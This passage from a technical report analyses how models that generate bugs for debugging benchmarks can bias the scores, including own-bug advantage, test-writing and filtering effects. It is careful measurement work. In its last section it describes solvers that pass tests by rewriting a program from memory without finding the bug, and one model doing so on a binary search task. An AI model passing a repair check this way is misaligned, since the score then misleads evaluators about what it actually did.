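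A bug can be hard to repair for reasons unrelated to how people program. Suppose a program calculates tax from a table of rates, and a generator changes one rate from 19% to 17%. If neither the task description nor the tests available to the solver reveal the correct rate, even an excellent solver can only guess, and the pass rate would be close to zero. Vague bug reports and several bugs in one program also make repairs harder. Removing the items that most solvers can repair, as *Precise Debugging Benchmark* did, makes the benchmark as a whole harder.

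Andrews and colleagues found that bugs planted by hand can be harder than real ones. Many real bugs are easy, and a representative collection would have to include them.

Difficult bugs are still useful for comparing strong solvers, which is a good reason to look for bugs harder than rule-based edits, as *Precise Debugging Benchmark* does. But the paper's pilot measured only how easy those edits were to repair, not how closely they resembled the mistakes programmers make.

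## How the generator can shape the scores

A generator can raise or lower its own score in several ways, and the same effects can extend to models that resemble it.

| What happens | Where it can happen | Likely effect on the generator's score |
|---|---|---|
| The solver reads code or bug reports in its own style | LM Rewrite, FeatAdd, any benchmark with model-written bug reports | Higher |
| The model inserts the kinds of bug it tends to make | Any prompted injection | Higher or lower |
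| A mistake by the model counts as the correct answer | Model-written tests, model judges | Higher |
| Another solver trains on the generator's output | Smaller or newer models | Higher for that solver |
| The builder keeps programs that the model got wrong | InspectCoder, FeatAdd | Lower |
| The builder drops bugs that the tested models repair | *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | Lower for those models |

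Most of the evidence comes from language and maths tasks, and only some of it carries over to code.

### Early measurements with text

A model that does well on its own test items may have written easy ones. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) compares language models' versions of two reading-comprehension datasets with the originals written by people. The models' versions were often valid but easier for language models to answer. An easy test can raise every model's score equally, so this result doesn't show that a generator has an advantage over other models.

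Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, proposed an early way to separate the two effects, called the *bias factor*. They first calculated a model's lead on a dataset, which is its score minus the average score of all the models tested. Then:

bias factor = lead on the model's own data − average lead on the other models' data

Suppose a model repairs 70% of the bugs it inserted and the average solver repairs 60% of them, a lead of 10 points. If the model's average lead on other models' bugs is 4 points, its bias factor is 6 points, or 0.06. Subtracting the average solver's score adjusts for the difficulty of each dataset, and subtracting the 4-point lead adjusts for the model's general skill.

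Six models generated data for three tasks: detecting what a user wants, finding names in text and rating how similar two sentences are. Mixtral-8x7B had the highest average bias factor, at +0.061, followed by GPT-4o at +0.033. Llama-3-8B did slightly worse on its own data, at −0.038. (The published average for the larger Llama-3-70B, −0.095, is actually the sum of its six values. The average is about −0.016.)

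Maheshwari and colleagues concluded that smaller models favor their own data and larger ones do not, but the results support this only for the two Mixtral models. GPT-4o had a higher bias factor than GPT-4o mini, and neither Llama model had a positive average. Mixtral-8x7B's average also depends heavily on one dataset of tweets and would be about +0.03 without it. With 200 test examples per dataset, many of the smaller differences could be noise.

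### When a wrong answer counts as right

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of such an advantage. They had seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, write benchmarks in maths and language understanding, then compared results on these with results on benchmarks written by people.

Their measure, *self-bias*, is a model's relative score on its own benchmark minus its relative score on the human benchmark. A relative score is the model's score divided by the average score of a group of reference models. If a model scores 66% on its own benchmark and the average is 60%, its relative score is 1.10. If it only matches the average on the human benchmark, its relative score there is 1.00 and its self-bias is 0.10. Self-bias across the seven models averaged 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding.

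Yuan and colleagues then tested three possible causes separately:

| Possible cause | What the model contributed | Maths | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language style | New wording for human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Question domain | Its own questions, with wording and answers from another source | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong labels | Its own answers to human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

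Wrong labels account for 67% of the sum of the three parts in maths and 80% in language understanding. The parts add up to more than the total self-bias, so these shares are approximate. OpenAI's o3-mini replaced the human annotators in the question-domain test, which could have added another bias.

A wrong label helps the model that wrote it because models tend to repeat their mistakes. Suppose a model writes an arithmetic question and puts the wrong answer in the answer key. If it makes the same error when taking the test, it gets the point, while a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

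In debugging benchmarks, a test oracle mostly prevents the generator's mistakes about what is correct from affecting the scores. The reference program usually comes from a person, the tests come from the original collection, and a computer runs them. If the generator attempts the binary search example and leaves `low <= high` in place because it wrongly treats that condition as correct, its program will still fail the test that searches for a missing value.

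If the other two causes carried over to code unchanged, about a third of the effect in maths and a fifth of the effect in language understanding would remain. These fractions are only rough guides, because the study included no programming tasks. The question-domain effect may also be weaker in code, because most injection methods start from existing programs, so the generator doesn't choose the subject. FeatAdd is an exception because its agent picks the feature to add.

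### Where a model's judgment still matters

A model can still shape the scores if it writes the tests. The software for *Precise Debugging Benchmark* checks such tests against the reference program, which removes tests that expect a wrong answer but can't reveal which cases the model left untested. If the same model repairs the code, its repair may also fail to handle those cases.

Suppose 10% of a solver's repairs contain a mistake in an unusual case. Tests from an independent source might catch four fifths of these mistakes, so 2% of its repairs would pass wrongly. If the solver's own tests catch only two fifths, 6% would pass wrongly, and its pass rate would be four points higher with no improvement in skill.

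*VIBEPASS* (2026) gives some reason to distrust tests that models write for themselves. When models had to write a test before repairing a program, their average success rate fell from 58.6% to 51.8%. But these tests guided the repair instead of scoring it, so the study doesn't show how much such tests would inflate a score.

DebugBench's filter checked GPT-4's explanation of each bug, so it may have removed bugs that GPT-4 did not understand. That would make the benchmark slightly easier for GPT-4. But GPT-4 could see the correct program when it wrote the explanations, so being able to explain a bug didn't mean it could find the bug later.

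A wrong category label can change the pass rate for a category, and also the overall score if the builder gives every category equal weight, but it can't turn a failed repair into a successful one. A model that judges whether repairs are good has more influence, because it can give higher scores to repairs that resemble its own. For DebugBench, GPT-4 only rated the realism of the bugs, so its ratings affect the case for trusting the benchmark but not the pass rates.

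*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of having a language model write a test and judge the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language pair, and all three models translated them. The main experiment used translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, which have relatively little training data.

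In one condition, the model that had written the texts also judged the translations. In another, a separate translation metric called MetricX-QE judged them. The researchers ranked the three translations of each text from 1 (best) to 3, and then compared each model's rank on its own benchmark with its average rank on the other two. A negative difference means that the model ranked better on its own:

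| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes texts, separate metric judges | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Model writes texts and judges | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

When a model both wrote the texts and acted as judge, it ranked itself first on average. The difference was negative in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, all except Gemini with Kurdish. The reference ranking came from only two other models, which could also be biased. But the first row of the table suggests that writing the texts gave a model some advantage even with an outside judge.

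Debugging benchmarks that score repairs with tests resemble the first row, because the generator doesn't judge the repairs. Claude's advantage in that row was only about a sixth as large as when it also judged. Even this smaller advantage may not carry over to code, because it seems to depend on how well the models write the language.

In Bemba and Aymara, Gemini's texts were often repetitive. At least ten repeated four-word sequences appeared in 22.3% of them, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's texts and none of Claude's. The models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did. Choosing each model's most varied texts reduced the effect. For Gemini, it was −0.170 with these texts, −0.207 with a random selection, and −0.240 with the least varied texts.

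When the models wrote in English, the advantage from writing the texts nearly disappeared, with values of 0.02, 0.05 and −0.08. Models write Python about as fluently as English, so this advantage may also be small in code, but that is a conjecture. In a separate test with English chat prompts, where the models also judged the answers, Gemini and Claude had values close to zero but GPT-4.1 still had a value of −0.205, so fluency doesn't remove every advantage when the generator is also the judge.

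Xu and colleagues also found that when a model had to supply a translation along with each text, it tended to write texts that it could translate well. This effect probably doesn't apply to bug injection, because a model that inserts a bug already has the correct program and so has no similar reason to avoid bugs that it couldn't fix.

### Familiar code and bug reports

The generator's style could matter more in debugging when the generator writes more of the item. In a program with one changed line, almost all the code comes from someone else. LM Rewrite replaces whole functions, and FeatAdd can add hundreds of lines, so a solver working on code it generated is more likely to benefit from the familiar style.

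*Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.1-Codex rewrote reference programs without changing what they did. Either the same model or a different one then inserted the bugs. On average, solvers repaired 76.2% of the original programs, 76.4% of the programs where the same model rewrote the code and inserted the bugs, and 74.8% of those where different models did.

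The builders suggest that using two models adds variation that makes the bugs harder. But with samples of about 500 programs, a 1.6-point difference could easily be due to chance, or the second model may have written harder bugs. Each solver's results also combine the programs that Claude rewrote with those that GPT-5.1-Codex rewrote, so they can't show whether Claude did better on code it had rewritten.

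Rewriting raised edit precision, the share of a solver's edits that were needed, by about three points regardless of which model inserted the bug. Code written by models may be easier for models to edit, but that advantage could apply to all models.

The generator's style can also enter a benchmark through the bug reports, even when people made the bugs. In R2E-Gym, for example, a language model wrote the problem descriptions, which average 265 tokens according to Sonwane and colleagues. The model-written reports in SWE-smith, BugInstruct and FeatAdd average between 304 and 333 tokens, while the human-written reports in SWE-bench Verified average 448.

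A related solver might interpret such a report more easily, for example because it would describe the same symptom in the same words. Sonwane and colleagues did not measure this. The translation results suggest that the effect is small, since the reports are in English, but a report also determines which details the solver gets. If the generator leaves out a detail it treats as obvious, a solver with the same tendencies may be more likely to guess it.

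### A shared stock of bugs

Models may draw many of their bugs from the same source. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, including several versions of ChatGPT, on completing code where programmers had made mistakes in the past. The models produced correct and buggy completions about equally often, and 44.44% of the bugs were identical to the historical ones.

Some bugs that look typical of one model may therefore be common human mistakes that many models have learned. If so, a solver from another company could be just as familiar with them, and the generator would have little advantage. The other 56% or so may include mistakes specific to one model, though the study doesn't show how many.

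Familiarity could also make a known bug harder for the solver to find, because the bug may look normal. The study offers some support for this, since the models repeated known bugs instead of avoiding them. But they were writing code with no warning of a bug, while a debugging solver is told that something is wrong.

### Training on the generator's output

A solver trained on the generator's output can learn the generator's patterns. Sonwane and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on successful repairs by Claude Sonnet 4, which had also made the FeatAdd bugs. They tested the trained model on SWE-bench Verified. If they had tested it on new FeatAdd bugs instead, the results could have reflected familiarity with Claude's particular bugs and ways of fixing them as well as general skill.

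The student was also trained only on solutions to bugs that its teacher could fix, which were fewer than half of the FeatAdd bugs. It might therefore share its teacher's strengths and weaknesses on a benchmark from the same source.

Choosing a generator from a different company than the solver doesn't guarantee that the two share fewer such habits. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave models the four possible answers to multiple-choice law questions but hid the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the same answer as Claude Haiku 4.5 in 42% of cases, while Mistral's Pixtral Large matched Haiku in 53%. These figures come from guessing legal answers, and the pattern could be different for bugs.

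### Selecting what a model got wrong

Selecting bugs that a model failed to repair lowers that model's score for a purely statistical reason, so the effect applies to code as well as text. Suppose three equally skilled solvers, A, B and C, each repair 800 of 1,000 bugs, and their successes are independent. To make the benchmark harder, the builder drops every bug that both A and B repaired.

A and B both repaired 640 bugs, which leaves 360. Of these, A repaired 160, B repaired a different 160, and neither repaired the last 40. C took no part in the selection, so it still repairs about 80% of what remains:

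| Solver | All 1,000 bugs | The remaining 360 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 44% |
| B | 80% | 44% |
| C | 80% | 80% |

C now seems far better than A and B, although all three are equally skilled. The gap would be smaller in practice because solvers tend to succeed on the same easy bugs. If all three always repair half of the bugs and each repairs 60% of the rest, the scores of A and B fall to 37.5% and C's score falls to 60%.

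Using more solvers also spreads the penalty among them. Suppose nine solvers each repair 80% of the bugs independently. Dropping every bug that at least seven of them repair would lower their average repair rate to about 62%, while an equally skilled model outside the group would still repair 80%.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in real data in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used 18 language models, one at a time, to remove easy questions from four datasets. Almost every model fell in the ranking when the questions had been filtered with a model built on the same pretrained base, and none rose. The filtering and test models had separate additional training, which shows that the penalty can affect a model that is closely related to the filtering model but not identical to it.

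Ovcharov shows that the effect can vary widely between models. He removed the law questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, Haiku scored 20.4% with the question hidden, the lowest of 13 models and below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5%. On a sample of the removed questions, Haiku had the highest score, 80.0%. The scores of models that answered more like Haiku tended to fall more after filtering, but the relationship was only moderate after excluding one model that nearly always chose the first option.

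*Precise Debugging Benchmark* used a milder filter, which removed about a quarter of its single-line items because at least seven of nine models had repaired them perfectly. The nine pass rates fell by between 5.7 and 8.8 points:

| Solver | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 84.7% | 79.0% | −5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (generator) | 83.8% | 78.1% | −5.7 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex (generator) | 82.0% | 76.1% | −5.9 |
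| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (generator) | 81.9% | 75.7% | −6.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 80.8% | 74.0% | −6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.2% | 71.4% | −6.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 77.4% | 70.3% | −7.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73.0% | 64.8% | −8.2 |
| Grok-Code-Fast | 67.1% | 58.3% | −8.8 |

The models' order stayed the same, which the builders take as evidence that the filter didn't create the differences between them. Weaker solvers lost more mainly because all nine models had passed nearly all the removed items. Each kept about the same number of failures in a smaller benchmark, which lowers scores most for the models with the most failures. But all nine took part in the selection, so the table can't show whether the filter lowered their scores relative to models that didn't. That is the unfairness in the example with A, B and C.

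Filtering can also raise the share of flawed items. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filtering models left more questions that human annotators disagreed on. If 3% of the items in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* were impossible to repair before filtering, the filter would have kept all of them and raised their share to about 4%.

The size of the penalty also depends on how consistently a model fails. If A's failures in the example were pure chance, its score would return to 80% on a second run. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) tested for this effect on a benchmark that compares agents with and without "skills" (packages of instructions). In cases selected because the skills seemed to hurt, the average loss was 56.2 points. In separate trials of the same cases, it was only 9.9 points, so most but not all of the original loss was chance. A builder who uses the same runs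 to filter and score includes both chance failures and consistent ones in the penalty.

Benchmarks of unintended bugs select for repair failures less directly. InspectCoder uses programs that Qwen2.5-Max got wrong when writing them, not programs it failed to repair. When the same model is tested as a solver, it is told that the program is faulty and can use the test results, so it may fix a simple slip at once. If the bug came from misreading the problem, the model may make the same mistake again, while an equally skilled model with different weaknesses might not. FeatAdd has a similar effect if its agent overlooked how two parts of a project interact.

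These effects can also cancel out. The three generators in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* took part in its filtering, so they could have gained from familiar bugs and lost from the selection. If a generator gained four points from familiarity and lost four from selection, its pass rate would be the same as with neither effect.

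## Measuring the generator's effect on scores

A solver's *own-bug advantage* is how much better it does on bugs it inserted than its general skill and the difficulty of those bugs would predict. The advantage can be negative. A single pass rate combines skill, difficulty, and own-bug advantage, so researchers need scores from several solvers on bugs from several generators to separate them.

### Separating skill, difficulty and own bugs

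A simple model of the score that solver m gets on generator g's bugs adds up four parts:

score(m, g) = μ + s_m + e_g + o_m

Here μ is the average score, s_m is how far m's skill is above or below average, and e_g is how much easier g's bugs are than average. The term o_m is m's advantage on its own bugs, and it applies only when m and g are the same model.

In DebugBench, GPT-4 made all the bugs. Tian and colleagues report that it repaired 75.0% of them and GPT-3.5 repaired 62.1%. Both scores contain the same μ and the same easiness, so these cancel out in the difference:

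75.0 − 62.1 = 12.9 = (skill of GPT-4 − skill of GPT-3.5) + own-bug advantage of GPT-4

GPT-4 could be 12.9 points more skilled with no advantage on its own bugs, 5 points more skilled with an advantage of 7.9, or 20 points more skilled with a disadvantage of 7.1. Testing more solvers on the same bugs wouldn't show which is true, because each new solver's skill is also unknown.

A second generator makes the difference. Suppose models A and B both insert bugs, and each tries to repair both sets. That gives two own scores and two crossed scores:

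score(A, A) + score(B, B) = 2μ + s_A + s_B + e_A + e_B + o_A + o_B

score(A, B) + score(B, A) = 2μ + s_A + s_B + e_A + e_B

Skill and easiness appear equally in both sums, so subtracting leaves only the own-bug terms:

mean own-bug advantage = (own scores − crossed scores) / 2

Put another way, A should lead B by the same margin on both sets of bugs. If A's lead is larger on A's bugs than on B's, at least one of the models has an own-bug advantage. These four scores can't show which one. (With only two models, the bias factor from the previous section has the same value for both and equals this mean.)

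A researcher can separate the two advantages by adding a solver that made none of the bugs. The difference between its scores on the two sets shows how much the sets differ in difficulty.

### DeepSeek and GPT on each other's bugs

Chen and colleagues published the solve rates that this calculation needs. Three models made bugs by modifying functions (LM Modify) and by rewriting them (LM Rewrite). Two of the three were also solvers. All solvers used the same agent program, with up to 250 actions per task. The table gives the percentage of bugs that each repaired, with scores on a solver's own bugs in bold:

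| Method | Generator | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Modify | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | **79.85** | 35.82 | 57.78 | 63.96 |
| LM Modify | GPT-5.4-mini | 75.17 | **56.04** | 59.06 | 66.78 |
| LM Modify | Qwen3.5-9B | 77.84 | 40.21 | 51.55 | 64.86 |
| LM Rewrite | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | **67.80** | 25.14 | 47.36 | 56.32 |
| LM Rewrite | GPT-5.4-mini | 60.66 | **31.86** | 45.15 | 55.93 |
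| LM Rewrite | Qwen3.5-9B | 70.90 | 38.52 | 48.36 | 72.84 |

Chen and colleagues use these rates to compare the difficulty of the methods. The estimates of own-bug advantage that follow are this report's own calculations. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, the means are:

- LM Modify: (79.85 + 56.04 − 75.17 − 35.82) / 2 = about 12.5 points
- LM Rewrite: (67.80 + 31.86 − 60.66 − 25.14) / 2 = about 6.9 points

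GLM-5.3-Flash made none of these bugs, so it can serve as the outside solver. It scored 1.3 points higher on GPT-5.4-mini's modifications than on DeepSeek's, so the two sets seem about equally difficult. GPT-5.4-mini scored 20.2 points higher on its own modifications than on DeepSeek's. Subtracting the 1.3 points leaves an own-bug advantage of 18.9 points. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives 6.0 points.

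An effect this large can change a comparison between solvers. GPT-5.4-mini trails GLM-5.3-Flash by 22 points on modifications made by DeepSeek, but by only 3 points on those GPT-5.4-mini made itself.

Chen and colleagues ran each test three times and published the means without error bars. The repair rates suggest how many bugs some sets contained. All four rates for GPT-5.4-mini's modifications correspond to whole numbers of repairs out of 298, and three of the four for its rewrites correspond to whole numbers out of 361. A set of 361 bugs would be a yield of 72.2% from the 500 starting points, which matches the highest published yield for LM Rewrite.

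If each set had roughly 270 to 360 bugs, both means have a standard error of at most about three points. Random variation in which bugs entered the sets is then very unlikely to explain the 12.5 points for LM Modify, and it would also rarely produce the 6.9 points for LM Rewrite.

Percentages can mislead when one solver scores much higher than another, because easier bugs can't raise a score of 95% by much. An alternative is odds, the number of successes per failure. Working on its own bugs multiplies a solver's odds of success by about 1.7 for LM Modify and 1.4 for LM Rewrite, so the advantage appears on both scales.

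### What a third generator changes

Some other scores in the table show the opposite. GPT-5.4-mini repaired 38.5% of Qwen3.5-9B's rewrites but only 31.9% of its own. Qwen3.5-9B's rewrites may have been easier, since DeepSeek also did better on them than on its own. But GLM-5.3-Flash did only slightly better on them, which isn't enough to explain GPT-5.4-mini's result.

With a third generator, there are three ways to estimate each model's own-bug advantage. Each compares the model's scores on its own bugs and on another generator's with the scores of a second solver on the same two sets:

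| Second solver | Other generator | DeepSeek, LM Modify | GPT, LM Modify | DeepSeek, LM Rewrite | GPT, LM Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | GPT or DeepSeek | +6.0 | +18.9 | +4.9 | +8.9 |
| GPT or DeepSeek | Qwen3.5-9B | +6.4 | +18.5 | +10.3 | +3.6 |
| GLM | Qwen3.5-9B | −4.2 | +8.3 | −2.1 | −3.5 |
| **Best fit to all three solvers** | | **+4.1** | **+16.6** | **+5.7** | **+4.3** |

If the score model were exactly right, the estimates in each column would differ only by chance. Only GPT-5.4-mini's advantage on its own modifications is positive in every estimate, and even that ranges from 8 to 19 points. The other three change sign when GLM-5.3-Flash is the second solver and Qwen3.5-9B is the other generator.

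The disagreement arises because solvers also differ in which other models' bugs they handle well. GLM-5.3-Flash scored lower on Qwen3.5-9B's bugs than on the other two sets, while GPT-5.4-mini scored higher on them than on DeepSeek's. The best fit misses the scores on other models' bugs by one to four points, so an own-bug advantage of four or five points is hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between solvers.

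Averaging the best-fit values gives 10.4 points for LM Modify and 5.0 for LM Rewrite, somewhat lower than the estimates from two generators.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next made none of the bugs, but it belongs to the same family as Qwen3.5-9B. It repaired 72.8% of Qwen3.5-9B's rewrites and about 56% of the rewrites by each of the other two generators, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini. How much of this gap of nearly 17 points is a family advantage depends on which solver is used for comparison. GLM-5.3-Flash scored only about 2 points higher on Qwen3.5-9B's rewrites, which suggests a large advantage. But DeepSeek scored 10 points higher on them than on GPT-5.4-mini's, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 13 points higher on them than on DeepSeek's. Measured against these two solvers, the family advantage is only 3 to 7 points.

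For modifications, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored about the same on bugs from a related Qwen model as on the others. General familiarity with Qwen's bugs would probably have raised its score there too.

DeepSeek wrote the training descriptions for SWE-at-Scale+, but this did not visibly help it either. It scored 15.3 points lower on SWE-at-Scale+ than on SWE-at-Scale, which didn't use such descriptions. GPT-5.4-mini scored 14.9 points lower and GLM-5.3-Flash only 6.8 points lower.

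### Bug reports and unequal sets

Chen and colleagues never gave a solver a bug report it had written, so familiarity with its own wording can't explain the advantage. But they don't say which model wrote the reports used for each score, and the rule could have created a different kind of advantage.

Suppose each generator wrote the reports for its own bugs, except when it was also the solver, in which case another model wrote them. DeepSeek would then read substitute reports on its own bugs, while every other solver read DeepSeek's. If the substitute reports made repairs five percentage points more likely, the calculation would show a five-point own-bug advantage even if none existed. Substitute reports that made repairs less likely would hide a real advantage. Having one outside model write all the reports would avoid both problems.

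The sets also contain different programs, because each set leaves out the files on which that generator failed. Judging by the published rates, Qwen3.5-9B produced about 194 usable modifications and GPT-5.4-mini produced 298. The easiness term accounts for one set being harder for every solver, but not for a set having more files from a project on which one solver does especially well. A cleaner calculation would use only the files for which every generator produced a bug.

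### Claude Sonnet 4 on its own bugs

The results of Sonwane and colleagues point in the opposite direction. If Claude Sonnet 4 had an own-bug advantage, GPT-5's lead over it should shrink on BugInstruct and FeatAdd, the two collections of Claude's bugs:

| Collection | Source of the bugs | GPT-5's lead over Claude | Claude's lead over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | Human edits | 5.2 | 30.7 |
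| SWE-smith | Several methods, many using o3-mini | 11.6 | 36.5 |
| BugInstruct | Claude, told to insert a bug | 13.2 | 41.2 |
| FeatAdd | Claude, adding a feature | 12.0 | 22.9 |

GPT-5's lead instead grows from 5.2 points on human edits to 12 or 13 on Claude's bugs. With R2E-Gym as the baseline, Claude's own-bug disadvantage is 8.0 points on BugInstruct and 6.8 on FeatAdd. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the published counts of successful runs imply that Claude made at least 3,000 attempts on each collection.

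GPT-5 also has a wide lead on SWE-smith, though, whose bugs Claude did not make. With SWE-smith as the baseline, Claude's disadvantage shrinks to 1.6 points on BugInstruct and 0.4 on FeatAdd. GPT-5 may be better at model-made bugs in general. It might also benefit on SWE-smith because some of the bugs came from o3-mini, another OpenAI model, but GPT-4o shows no such benefit, since Claude's lead over GPT-4o is larger on SWE-smith than on R2E-Gym.

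With GPT-4o as the second solver, Claude has a 7.8-point disadvantage on FeatAdd and a 10.5-point advantage on BugInstruct, both relative to R2E-Gym. GPT-4o repaired only 13.4% of the BugInstruct bugs, so bugs designed to be subtle may have been especially hard for a weaker model. Claude's disadvantage is more consistent on FeatAdd, but its size still depends heavily on the baseline.

SWE-bench Verified could serve as a baseline because its bugs come from real issues. Claude leads GPT-5 by 1.2 points there, and relative to that baseline, Claude would have a disadvantage of 13 to 14 points on its own bugs. But if Claude had seen more of the benchmark's solutions during training than GPT-5 had, its score on human bugs would be too high, and its advantage on its own bugs would look too low. Yuan and colleagues had this problem outside programming. Some of their models seemed to do unusually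 badly on benchmarks made by any model, which they traced to inflated scores on the human benchmark used for comparison. Comparing the models' scores on bugs from different generators avoids the need for such a baseline.

### Different bugs for the same tasks

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) solved the problem of unequal sets by collecting bugs from four sources for the same programming tasks. Its benchmark, BugSourceBench, is based on BigCodeBench. For the first source, two people made one to four small changes to each correct program. The second and third sources were Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which each tried to solve every task up to 16 times, stopping at the first program that ran but failed a test. For the fourth, people edited wrong solutions by gpt-5-mini without correcting them.

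Only tasks with a bug from every source entered the test set, which has 127 tasks in the main experiments. The solvers saw the output of the failed tests. The table gives their pass rates in percent:

| Solver | Human bugs | gpt-5-mini's errors, edited by people | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's errors | gpt-oss-20b's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.3 | 30.8 | **7.1** | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 51.6 | 22.8 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
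| GPT-5.2 | 67.7 | 53.5 | 44.9 | 50.4 |
| o4-mini | 70.9 | 56.7 | 44.9 | 49.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | 81.1 | 51.2 | 44.9 | 44.9 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did no better on its own errors than on gpt-oss-20b's, while DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B did about one point better on Qwen's errors than on gpt-oss-20b's. Relative to DeepSeek, Qwen's advantage on its own errors is therefore about −1 point, which is effectively zero because one repair is worth 0.8 points. The scores are so close to the minimum, however, that even a substantial disadvantage would be hard to detect.

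The crossed scores also show that a low score on a model's own errors doesn't prove it has a blind spot. *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2025) measured how often models fixed their own wrong answers to MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises. All of them fixed fewer than 10%, and the best, Qwen-Coder, averaged 7.2%. The researchers suggest that a model often repeats the misunderstanding that caused the error. That may be right, but they didn't test the models on each other's errors. In BugSourceBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 7.1% on its own errors, which would also look like a blind spot if it hadn't done just as badly on gpt-oss-20b's errors.

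The larger solvers can be used to test whether models are better at repairing errors made by a model from their own family, since GPT-5.2, o4-mini and gpt-oss-20b all come from OpenAI. GPT-5.2 scored 5.5 points higher on gpt-oss-20b's errors than on Qwen's, and o4-mini scored 4.7 points higher. Claude Sonnet scored the same on both, so the apparent family advantage is about five points. But that amounts to only six or seven repairs, and the advantage disappeared when Choi and colleagues withheld the test output. All three solvers then did slightly worse on gpt-oss-20b's errors than on Qwen's.

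The effect would look much larger in the same data if human bugs were the baseline. From human bugs to gpt-oss-20b's errors, GPT-5.2's score drops by 17.3 points and Claude Sonnet's drops by 36.2, which would imply a family advantage of 18.9 points for GPT-5.2. Most of this comes from Claude Sonnet's unusually high score on human bugs. GPT-5.2 would still have an "advantage" of 13.4 points if Qwen's errors replaced gpt-oss-20b's, even though Qwen isn't an OpenAI model.

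Choi and colleagues also provide a rough measure of what practice on one source of bugs is worth. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to insert and repair bugs, with a pool of example bugs to keep its own bugs realistic. One version used only human bugs as examples, and another only bugs from language models:

| Examples in training | Human bugs | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's errors | gpt-oss-20b's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
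| Human | 67.5 | 11.8 | 11.0 |
| Language models | 65.4 | 13.4 | 17.3 |

The formula for the mean own-bug advantage also works here, with kinds of training in place of models. With the two columns of model errors averaged first, it gives an advantage of about three points for bugs from the same kind of source as the training examples. This is weak evidence, since three points is about four tasks out of 127, but the effect is in the expected direction on all three sets.

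### Averages that hide the own scores

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* has three generators that were also solvers, which is enough for the full calculation. Its published breakdown by generator, however, averages over the solvers:

| Generator | Items | Average pass rate | Average bug recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 1,809 | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,937 | 71.0% | 75.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,988 | 67.8% | 67.6% |

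GPT-5.1-Codex's bugs were the easiest to repair and Claude's the hardest, with an 11-point gap between their average scores. Any advantage models have in repairing their own bugs can't explain much of this gap. If the averages cover the nine main solvers, only one score in nine on each set comes from the model that made the bugs, so even an 18-point advantage would raise the average by just 2 points. Most of the gap must therefore come from the bugs themselves. It was probably wider before the builders removed the items that most solvers had repaired perfectly.

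For the same reason, we can learn almost nothing from the averages about whether models score higher on bugs they inserted themselves. The 78.8% average on GPT-5.1-Codex's bugs could come from all nine solvers scoring 78.8%, or from GPT-5.1-Codex scoring 95% and the other eight averaging 76.8%.

A hidden advantage of that kind could affect the ranking. GPT-5.1-Codex made about 32% of the bugs, so a 12-point advantage on its own bugs, close to the LM Modify estimate, would account for almost 4 points of its 76.1% overall pass rate. Without those points, and with the other scores unchanged, it would drop from third to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. The builders could check for this advantage without running new tests by publishing each solver's pass rate on each generator's bugs.

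In the set with multi-line bugs, Claude Opus 4.7 generated all 228 repository-level items, nearly half of the total. It repaired 75.8% of the whole set, while GPT-5.5, which generated none of the bugs, repaired 84.3%. Claude may have an advantage in repairing its own bugs, but any such advantage was too small to offset GPT-5.5's lead on the rest of the benchmark or in general skill. If the two models were equally skilled, Claude would have to score about 18 points lower on the repository-level items because it generated them to account for the gap.

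## Passing the tests without debugging

A solver can pass every test without finding the inserted bug, by writing a new solution from the task description or reproducing one from memory. The pass rate then measures something other than debugging. It also hardly depends on which model inserted the bug, because the solver didn't work on that bug.

### Rewriting and remembering

*Regeneration* means rewriting a program instead of locating the fault. It is easy for binary search because the solver has seen the standard algorithm many times in training. A solver that receives the version with `low <= high` and the instruction to find a value in a sorted list can ignore the loop condition and write out that algorithm. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports a case in which GPT-5.2 was asked to debug a binary search program and rewrote the entire solution.

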